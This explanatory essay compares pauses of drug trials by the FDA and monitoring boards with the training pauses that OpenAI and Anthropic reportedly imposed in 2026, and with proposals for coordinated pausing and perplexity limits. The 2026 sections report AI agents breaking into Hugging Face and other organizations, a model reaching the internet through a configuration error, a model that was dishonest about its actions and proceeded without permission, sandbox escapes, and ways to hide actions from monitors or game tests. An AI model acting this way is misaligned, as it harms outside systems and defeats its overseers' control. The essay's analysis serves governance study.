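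The case for speed was weaker than in 1989, when patients were taking dangerous drugs every day. In March 2021 the FDA had not yet authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine, and the company did not plan to apply for several weeks. NIAID could have given the company a day to correct the announcement at little risk to anyone. A private correction might not have stayed private, though, since the letter reached two newspapers within hours of the agency's statement.

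But the public statement got results quickly. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis within three days and this time disclosed the unresolved cases. The harm to public confidence is harder to establish, because several European countries had suspended the vaccine earlier that month over rare blood clots, and reports of clots continued after the dispute ended.

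## Harm in one trial, halts in many: gene therapy in 2003 and Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

A monitoring board's advice does not apply to a competitor's trial, and its members do not see other companies' confidential results. But the FDA receives safety reports from many sponsors, and it can stop several of their trials at once by placing each on clinical hold.

### What a clinical hold requires

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, no new participants may start taking the drug during a hold, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. A partial hold restricts only some of the work.

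For the earliest trials in people, the main grounds are:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- unqualified investigators
- misleading or incomplete information for those investigators
- too little information for the FDA to judge the risk

In later trials, the FDA can also act if the design clearly cannot answer the trial's question. It can stop a trial because information is missing, without having to show that the drug is dangerous.

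Before imposing a clinical hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. According to FDA guidance, these discussions resolve most potential holds. If they fail, only a division director or acting director may impose the hold, according to FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2018), and the FDA must give the sponsor its reasons in writing within 30 days. The sponsor must then answer every deficiency in the letter. The FDA has 30 calendar days to reply to a complete answer, a deadline Congress set by law in 1997.

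The FDA may refuse to lift the hold, which stays in place until the agency lifts it, even if the deadline passes. A sponsor that waited 30 days for its letter, spent two weeks answering and then waited another 30 days would lose 74 days before the FDA first decided whether to lift the hold. The FDA's 30 days do not start until the sponsor's answer is complete. The 2018 revision of the manual therefore set a time by which the agency should tell a sponsor that its answer is incomplete, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). If the problems cannot be resolved, the FDA can terminate the sponsor's permission to test the drug, which ends all the trials under it.

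### Two leukemias in Paris

In 2002 a gene therapy trial at the Necker Hospital in Paris seemed to have cured most of its patients. The children had X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), an inherited disease that leaves infants without a working immune system and, if untreated, usually kills them through infections in their first year. Alain Fischer's team took blood-forming stem cells from each child's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to insert a working copy of the faulty gene, and returned the cells. Nine of the 11 children developed working immune systems.

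A retrovirus inserts its genes into a cell's chromosomes at roughly random places. In August 2002 doctors found a leukemia-like disease in a boy treated almost three years earlier. The virus had inserted itself in LMO-2, a gene that can drive leukemia when it is switched on in the wrong cells. In December Fischer reported a second case, in which the virus had inserted itself just beside the same gene.

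The first case alone left room for doubt, partly because the boy had a family history of childhood cancer, but the second removed most of that doubt. NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003) give the normal rate of this broad type of leukemia as 3.7 per 100,000 children. Even allowing for a higher rate in toddlers, the chance that two of nine children would develop it by coincidence within three years is well below one in 100,000.

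The risk was still hard to estimate. Christof von Kalle, who analyzed the children's cells, calculated that about one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to LMO-2 to activate it. At the trial's doses, a child might have received 500 to 1,000 cells with such an insertion, yet most of the children had not fallen ill. A third child had insertions near the gene but no sign of the cells multiplying. Von Kalle concluded that an insertion near LMO-2 probably did not cause leukemia on its own, but nobody knew what else was needed.

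### Which trials were similar enough

After the first case, the FDA halted the three US trials that most resembled the French one. All three aimed to treat severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), and only one had begun treating patients, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. Philip Noguchi, the official in charge of gene therapy, said that the likely benefits of other trials still outweighed their risks. BioCentury's *Abstinence may not be safer* (2002) reported that in October an FDA advisory committee could not determine whether the treatment was riskier than the alternatives. The committee recommended letting the three trials proceed with new consent forms and monitoring for leukemia, but the second case came before any had restarted.

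On 14 January 2003 the FDA extended the hold to every active trial that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. This stopped about 27 more trials, according to the announcement and news report reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003). The agency had switched from halting trials that treated the same disease to halting trials that used the same technique. The 30 halted trials were about half of all US trials using retroviruses, and the rest put genes into other kinds of cells.

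The choice of stem cells had a biological basis, since a stem cell can keep dividing for years, so a single bad insertion has time to produce a cancer, while a mature immune cell usually has a shorter life. But the FDA had no direct evidence of harm in the 27 trials. It had reviewed reports from all US studies using retroviruses and found no leukemia caused by the treatment. This was only partly reassuring because the French cases had taken nearly three years to appear.

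NIH asked for a broader halt in a letter that month, urging investigators to stop enrolling and treating patients in trials that used retroviruses in any kind of blood cell, including mature immune cells. Theodore Friedmann, who chaired NIH's advisory committee on gene research, explained that nobody was sure at the time which kind of cell had become cancerous. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania voluntarily stopped his HIV trial, although patients with similarly modified mature cells had been followed for hundreds of patient-years with no cases of leukemia.

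NIH could only recommend a halt, while the FDA could order one, but hospital ethics committees often treated NIH's advice as binding. Steven Rosenberg, a cancer researcher, told NIH's committee that one hospital ethics committee had put off considering a new trial because of the letter. His melanoma patients typically had less than a year to live, so a leukemia that might appear in three years mattered much less to them than to an infant.

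Germany had halted all treatment with retrovirally modified cells in September 2002, after the first case, according to the country's regulator for such treatments, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002). In February 2003 its experts chose more detailed criteria for deciding which trials could continue. They considered the patients' age and disease, the type and number of modified cells, how many copies of the virus each cell carried, and how much the cells were likely to multiply. These criteria are more closely tied to the suspected cause of the leukemias than the FDA's two-part test, but they required reviewing every trial, which takes longer than a general halt.

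### Restarting trial by trial

The FDA's January order already allowed exceptions. Sponsors could ask to continue treating fatal or life-threatening diseases that had no workable alternative, provided they told patients about both leukemias and had a plan to monitor for new cases. Noguchi also said the agency might lift some holds before its advisers met if stopping a trial seemed more likely to hurt patients than continuing it.

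NIH's committee met on 10 February and concluded that the leukemias were a serious inherent risk of the French treatment. It recommended limiting gene therapy for X-SCID to children whose stem cell transplant had failed or who had no suitable donor. It did not find enough evidence to stop other retroviral trials. NIH adopted its recommendations as policy.

Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy* reported that the FDA's advisers met on 28 February and voted 19 to 1 that trials should proceed if patients had no acceptable alternative. According to California Healthline's *FDA Panel Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*, they wanted to restrict two X-SCID trials to patients who had exhausted every other treatment, with looser terms for a trial in a related immune disease. They thought the 27 more distantly related trials could resume with full warnings and careful monitoring.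 The advisers favored case-by-case decisions, so there was no common restart date like the end of a stock market halt.

Other countries considered the same two cases and chose differently.

| Country | Position by June 2003 |
|---|---|
| France | Fischer's team planned to enroll nobody for about a year |
| Germany | Some of the halted trials had resumed |
| United Kingdom | The London X-SCID trial had kept enrolling |
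| Italy | Regulators were deciding whether to lift holds case by case |
| Japan | SCID trials remained on hold, and other gene therapy trials could proceed |

The countries differed partly because they disagreed about the alternative treatment. Many of the children could have had a transplant from a parent who was only a half match. NIH's committee wanted doctors to try that before gene therapy. A British working party did not accept that transplants should come first, and one member of NIH's committee observed that European specialists were more skeptical of half-matched transplants. If a transplant is less likely to work, a patient loses more when gene therapy stops, and the same risk of leukemia may no longer justify a halt.

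Later evidence did not settle whether stopping the 27 trials had been a false alarm. A committee of the American Society of Gene Therapy reviewed earlier animal and human studies and found no sign of the virus inserting near LMO-2, but few researchers had kept their animals alive long enough for a slow cancer to appear. In 2005 a third French child developed leukemia and the FDA again suspended three US SCID trials, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption*. The FDA's advisers again recommended that two of the trials treat only patients who had not responded to other reasonable options.

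A company can apply the same reasoning across its products. In 2021 bluebird bio stopped selling one gene therapy after reports of cancer in a trial of another, because both used the same virus to carry the gene. Clinical Trials Arena reported that the company's investigation then found the virus "very unlikely" to have caused one of the cases, and that doctors revised the diagnosis in the other. If those findings are right, the halt in sales was a false alarm, but both findings came from the company and investigators in its trial.

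### AstraZeneca's pause in 2020

On 6 September 2020 AstraZeneca stopped giving its Covid-19 vaccine in trials around the world after a participant in Britain developed an unexplained illness. The company called the pause voluntary and said its standard review process had triggered it to let independent committees examine the safety data. CNN (2020) instead reported that the monitoring board had stopped the trial, and that a similar illness had caused a brief pause in July.

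After an independent safety review, the British regulator recommended restarting the trial, and it had resumed there by 13 September (Baker, 2020, *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light*). Brazil, South Africa and Japan followed over the next few weeks. The FDA authorized the US restart on 23 October, 47 days after the pause began.

No official account explains the difference. FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Resumes U.S. COVID-19 Vaccine Trial* noted that neither the company nor the FDA had shared the review's findings. The American review is known to have differed in scope. AstraZeneca said the FDA had examined safety data from its trials globally, and FDAnews cited reports that the agency had looked into two participants with possible neurological problems.

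The evidence was also ambiguous. Participants had developed symptoms including limb weakness and changed sensation. Fortune (2020) reported that documents sent to other volunteers described these as either unlikely to be linked to the vaccine or impossible to attribute with the available evidence. On either description, a regulator that needs evidence of harm to keep a trial stopped could let it restart. The FDA could reasonably ask for more data, because its rules allow it to require enough information to judge the risk.

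Politics may also have prolonged the review. In August President Trump accused a "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines, and in September he suggested that one could be ready by Election Day (Medical Xpress, 2021). Officials who feared that the public would distrust a rushed vaccine had a reason to be visibly thorough, although there is no direct evidence that this did so.

The FDA eventually reached the same conclusion as the other regulators. Its extra weeks of review were not necessarily wasted, because a longer review might have found something worse. But they delayed the US results during a pandemic. The volunteers were mostly healthy and could safely wait for an injection, so the burden of waiting fell mainly on people outside the trial, unlike in 2003, when a halt could deprive a sick child of treatment.

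AstraZeneca's pause applied across countries but did not extend to other companies' vaccines. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial that autumn over a separate safety concern and was preparing to restart as AstraZeneca's US trial resumed, Citeline's *Coronavirus Update* reported. Regulators in 2003 had identified a mechanism that other trials shared, but nobody in 2020 had established that AstraZeneca's vaccine caused the illness, so there was much less reason to suspect another company's product.

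### One board for several vaccines

The monitoring board that objected to AstraZeneca's efficacy figure in 2021 also oversaw other companies' trials and could compare them. Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines, funded large trials of several candidates, including those from Moderna, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Novavax. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* (2021) explains that a single board for all of them was meant to coordinate oversight, make the trials' designs more alike and let members apply safety findings from one trial to the others.

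The trials enrolled more than 100,000 people, many of them older or already ill, so some were bound to develop serious illnesses by coincidence. If an illness strikes 1 in 10,000 people over the course of a trial, vaccinated or not, a single placebo group of 15,000 would have about one or two cases, too few to estimate the normal rate reliably. Four such groups together would have about six. A board that sees all four trials can better judge whether two cases among one company's vaccinated volunteers are unusual, and can check whether the same illness is appearing with other vaccines.

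This arrangement went against the FDA's usual caution about people serving on boards for competing products. Members knew how one company's vaccine was performing while they judged another's, which could affect how much risk they would tolerate in the second. One mistaken judgment could also affect every trial, whereas separate boards might disagree and expose the error. But if four separate boards each saw one odd case, each could dismiss it, while a shared board would see what looked like a pattern.

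Members of the shared Covid-19 vaccine board wrote that it could be a model for future emergencies that require several treatments at once, according to ACRP's *DSMB Reports How it Monitored the COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (2021), but they had an interest in judging their own work favorably. The board's coverage also depended on who paid for a trial. Pfizer financed its own and had a separate board, so the shared board did not oversee the first Covid-19 vaccine that the FDA authorized.

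## The pauses AI developers imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed parts of their work several times in 2026, usually without having said beforehand what would make them do so. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to start again, whereas a drug company whose trial is on clinical hold must satisfy the FDA before it can resume.

### The attack on Hugging Face

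In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but some broke into Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. The agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

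METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring software worked.

OpenAI learned only after the attack that its models had had access to a shared message board during months of training, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The company's monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which a model used tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI missed the danger and could not halt it because it was not measuring it.

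### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI began on 20 July by shutting down the service that ran its training containers (closed environments for individual tasks), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. Engineers then reviewed the halted work case by case and let some of it restart under tighter controls.

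On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It cited the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. The company described the two weeks in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of the pause only after it ended.

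OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI stressed in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products.

OpenAI also described a new rule for individual runs that works much like a circuit breaker. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

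The rule therefore favors stopping when there is doubt. The half hour gives a false alarm time to clear, like the 15-second wait before a pause in a single stock. A mistaken halt interrupts only one run, so OpenAI can tolerate many of them. But it estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. One weakness is that the research team, which loses time when a run stops, helps decide whether to stop it.

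### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, where it queried a public chatbot. A month earlier the company had described new network controls designed to prevent a single compromised system from giving a model unauthorized internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

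Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and concluded that agents could not "trivially exploit" any remaining route while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October.

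Making the restart depend on a test suits this danger better than a fixed pause would. Waiting alone would not have removed the flaws, and the test found several that OpenAI's August work had missed. But OpenAI designed the test and judged the result itself, and it told the public on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed.

Outsiders had some access. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

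### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said the model was a separate case from the training pause, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, though some coverage treated the decision as part of the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission.

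OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the decision stopped a product but not the research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business because users would not have been well served. Safety and commercial interest favored the same choice here, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

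OpenAI also published guidelines for documenting, before a training run, why the run should be safe. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI. Staff should record dissenting views and imagine beforehand how a run could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve it.

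Mowshowitz would add the board and some technical staff as approvers so that the decision does not rest with a single level of management. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when safeguards block it. If OpenAI follows the guidelines, staff will have to justify a run before it starts, which could prevent some of the emergencies that led to the summer's halts.

### Anthropic's summer halts

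Anthropic had already held back Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

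Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This was a restart condition, although Anthropic set the criteria and judged whether the teams met them.

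Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

### The steps of 30 November

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November had no trigger. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. Amodei described three measures:

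- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued.
- It postponed the general release of some new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse meet a higher standard.
- It began an experiment with a 14-day waiting period, during which staff may not use a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

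The pretraining delay has a minimum length and can be extended. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as writing, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic said it was using the time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, from theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Both figures are checkable measures of effort, but neither shows how much safer the next model will be.

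*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, argued that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, because outsiders had not seen the original schedule and would not see the day pretraining began. The critic still believed that the date had moved, because Anthropic had reported a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

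The same critic suspected the essay was partly publicity, since it appeared 11 days after the listing. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, but index funds also had to buy the stock then, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

The 14-day rule is harder to verify than the delay because someone would have to log every use of the new model and decide which research counted as safety work. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and wants Congress to require a longer wait.

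Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay matters less to the overall speed of development. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported. Even if the delay had stopped all progress for six weeks, a company improving at twice its earlier rate would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had before.

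### What the written policies required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already contained triggers before 2026. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A clinical trial's monitoring board can be overruled too, but its members do not work for the sponsor.

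These triggers explain only part of what happened. Astra's possible Critical rating contributed to the August pause, but the Hugging Face attack, the September escape and the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra were failures of containment or behavior. A capability threshold can show that a model could do damage, but it cannot detect an attack the model is already carrying out. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told NPR that the companies were "kind of improvising as they go", according to WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*.

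Both companies had also written exceptions for competition into their policies. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (steamdeveloper.pages.dev, 2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and rewrote its safety pledge. Time's *Inside Anthropic* had described the pledge as a bar on releasing models above certain capability levels without strong enough safeguards. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that the pledge now lapses once the company no longer considers itself well ahead of its rivals. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), a spokeswoman said government policy had shifted towards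 competitiveness and growth, and that discussions of safety had made little headway at the federal level.

The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called this the end of an experiment in voluntary self-government. Its author wanted Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a pause, but thought that stopping merely to honor the old policy would look like self-sabotage. If a trigger binds only one company and is met when rivals are close behind, that company has a strong reason to rewrite the rule, and no one can prevent it.

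Amodei promised to stop if AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of how Anthropic would decide that it couldn't be.

### What rivals released meanwhile

On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol minutes later. A company can therefore stop training its most capable models and still launch a product. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic's proposals, counted four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them Gemini 4 Neon. Google had disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May.

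Chinese developers also kept going. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company cited this loss to argue for common standards, which gave it a reason to emphasize the loss. The autumn releases don't show how large the loss was, because rivals had probably trained much of what they shipped before the pause began.

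After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new top-level model for the rest of the year unless a competitor caught up. He advised against announcing this as a commitment because of legal concerns. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, along with Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organizations only. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told CNBC that the company had asked for "pacing, not pausing".

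## Proposals for a shared trigger: coordinated pausing, common limits and waiting periods

When a company pauses alone, its rivals can carry on. Anthropic, for example, released a new model two days into OpenAI's September halt. Three published proposals would slow several developers at once. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed that every leading developer should pause when any one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous ability in a model. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested a shared limit on how capable models may become. Eight days later Dario Amodei outlined a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one.

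### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), set out five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
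4. The developer of the failed model contains it, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a set safety threshold.

Besides halting training, developers would restrict customers' access to similar models already on sale, which they can do only if they have not released those models for download. They would also withhold related research papers so that nobody else could quickly build a model with the same abilities.

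Alaga and Schuett do not say how bad a test result has to be to trigger a pause. They want a high danger threshold because a pause is intrusive, but they want to miss few dangerous models. They also leave open which models count as "similar", which determines who has to stop. The FDA had to decide which gene therapy trials were similar enough to halt. In 2002, after a patient in a French trial developed leukemia, it halted the three most similar US trials. In January 2003, after a second case, it extended the halt to every trial that used retroviruses to put genes into blood stem cells. A regulator can widen the group as evidence arrives, but companies bound by a contract would have to agree beforehand on which models count as similar.

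Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. If the two standards were the same, a developer could adjust a model until it barely passed, resume training and soon fail again.

The scheme might have extended OpenAI's August pause to other developers. If the leading developers had already agreed that signs of "Critical" hacking ability, like those OpenAI found in Astra, counted as a failure, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop work on similar models. Without such an agreement, only OpenAI had to respond to its finding.

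### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the developers to it.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers stop | Who decides on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | Auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
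| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | Auditor | Regulator | Regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest form of coordinated pausing to start but the least reliable, since a single developer who ignores it might cause severe harm. A pausing agreement adds contractual penalties. But courts in many countries rarely force a company to carry out a contract, so a developer could break the agreement and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett think penalties tied to revenue might make this too expensive.

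Alaga and Schuett favor a mutual auditor for the near term and a legal requirement eventually. The auditor would test every participant's models, tell the other companies when a model failed and give permission to restart. This resembles the shared monitoring board for Covid-19 vaccines, except that a failed test at one company would automatically stop the others. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought that only ARC Evals, now called METR, could do the job. METR has since investigated OpenAI's agents and assessed Anthropic, so one outside group already works with two rivals.

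Competitors could also exploit a shared pause. A leading developer might dishonestly trigger one to delay its rivals. If each developer had its own auditor, a lagging company might welcome a failed test because the pause would give it time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose countering this with transparent testing and whistleblower protection, reasoning that several teams would have to cooperate to fake a failure.

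### Competition law and other obstacles

An agreement among rivals to hold back their products restricts supply, as a cartel does. Article 101(1) of the EU's Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade, and a court might not accept public benefit as a justification.

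Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest several ways around the antitrust problem. Developers could each promise to pause without discussing it with one another, or let an auditor tell the others about a failed test. Governments could also grant a limited exemption, as they have in other industries. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Stock exchanges coordinate their halts through rules that the SEC has to approve, so they don't have to rely on private agreements with competitors.

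Developers could also game the tests by training a model to pass them while it remained dangerous. Keeping the test questions secret would make this harder. Customers may get a different model from the one that passed. The version of GPT-4 that outside evaluators audited differed from the version OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett propose comparing digital fingerprints of the two models, although developers often keep updating a model after release.

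A pause on large training runs might end with a sudden jump in ability. Developers confined to smaller models would keep improving their methods and could apply all the improvements at once when the pause ended. Safety research can add to the jump. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the computing power and data available for safety work during a pause, which would also slow the safety work.

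Their answer to worries about China is less convincing now. They thought the concern was overblown because pauses would be short, US export controls limited China's supply of chips, and Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models while they feared their government's reaction. By November 2026, Amodei was writing that American developers were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker. A pause of a few weeks fits within that lead, but one that lasts until researchers solve a hard problem may not.

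Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits they expect from coordinated pausing, but they cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. People who disagree widely about where to set the threshold could all agree with that statement.

### A common limit based on perplexity

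Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit before anyone reaches it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most of a model's general ability comes from pretraining, and that later techniques mainly draw out what is already there. He therefore proposes that developers track how good pretraining has become, using perplexity as the measure.

Before each token of a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

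log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. If a model gave the three tokens in a passage probabilities of 50, 25 and 50 percent, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.92, and the perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on data it keeps out of training, currently its own internal code. The table gives the scores Pachocki reports. The third column converts each score into the probability the model typically gave the correct token, assuming natural logarithms as in the formula.

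| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where the model would be about as unsure of the next token as of a coin toss. He extrapolated this window from recent progress and does not know what the new abilities would be. He concedes that nobody could have predicted the scores at which earlier abilities appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities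 would fall where". The window is therefore a reason to expect surprises and test more widely, but it does not identify a particular danger.

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began solving one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because AI would be improving the process that makes AI more capable. He attributes most of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing power, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Mowshowitz does not doubt the account but points out that almost everything about the models improves over time, so the fall in perplexity may not have caused the sudden improvement in mathematics.

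### The milestone and the missing details

Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to reach a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out while it works and look for signs of bad behavior. He expects present methods of checking models to become less reliable as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested or trained. After reaching the first milestone, developers would set a new limit and milestone.

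The wait would have no end date, which gives every developer a reason to help solve the monitoring problem but also means that a limit could last for years if the research failed. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses such a model.

He acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody cares about predicting tokens for its own sake. Perplexity also does not reflect advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which has made models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity.

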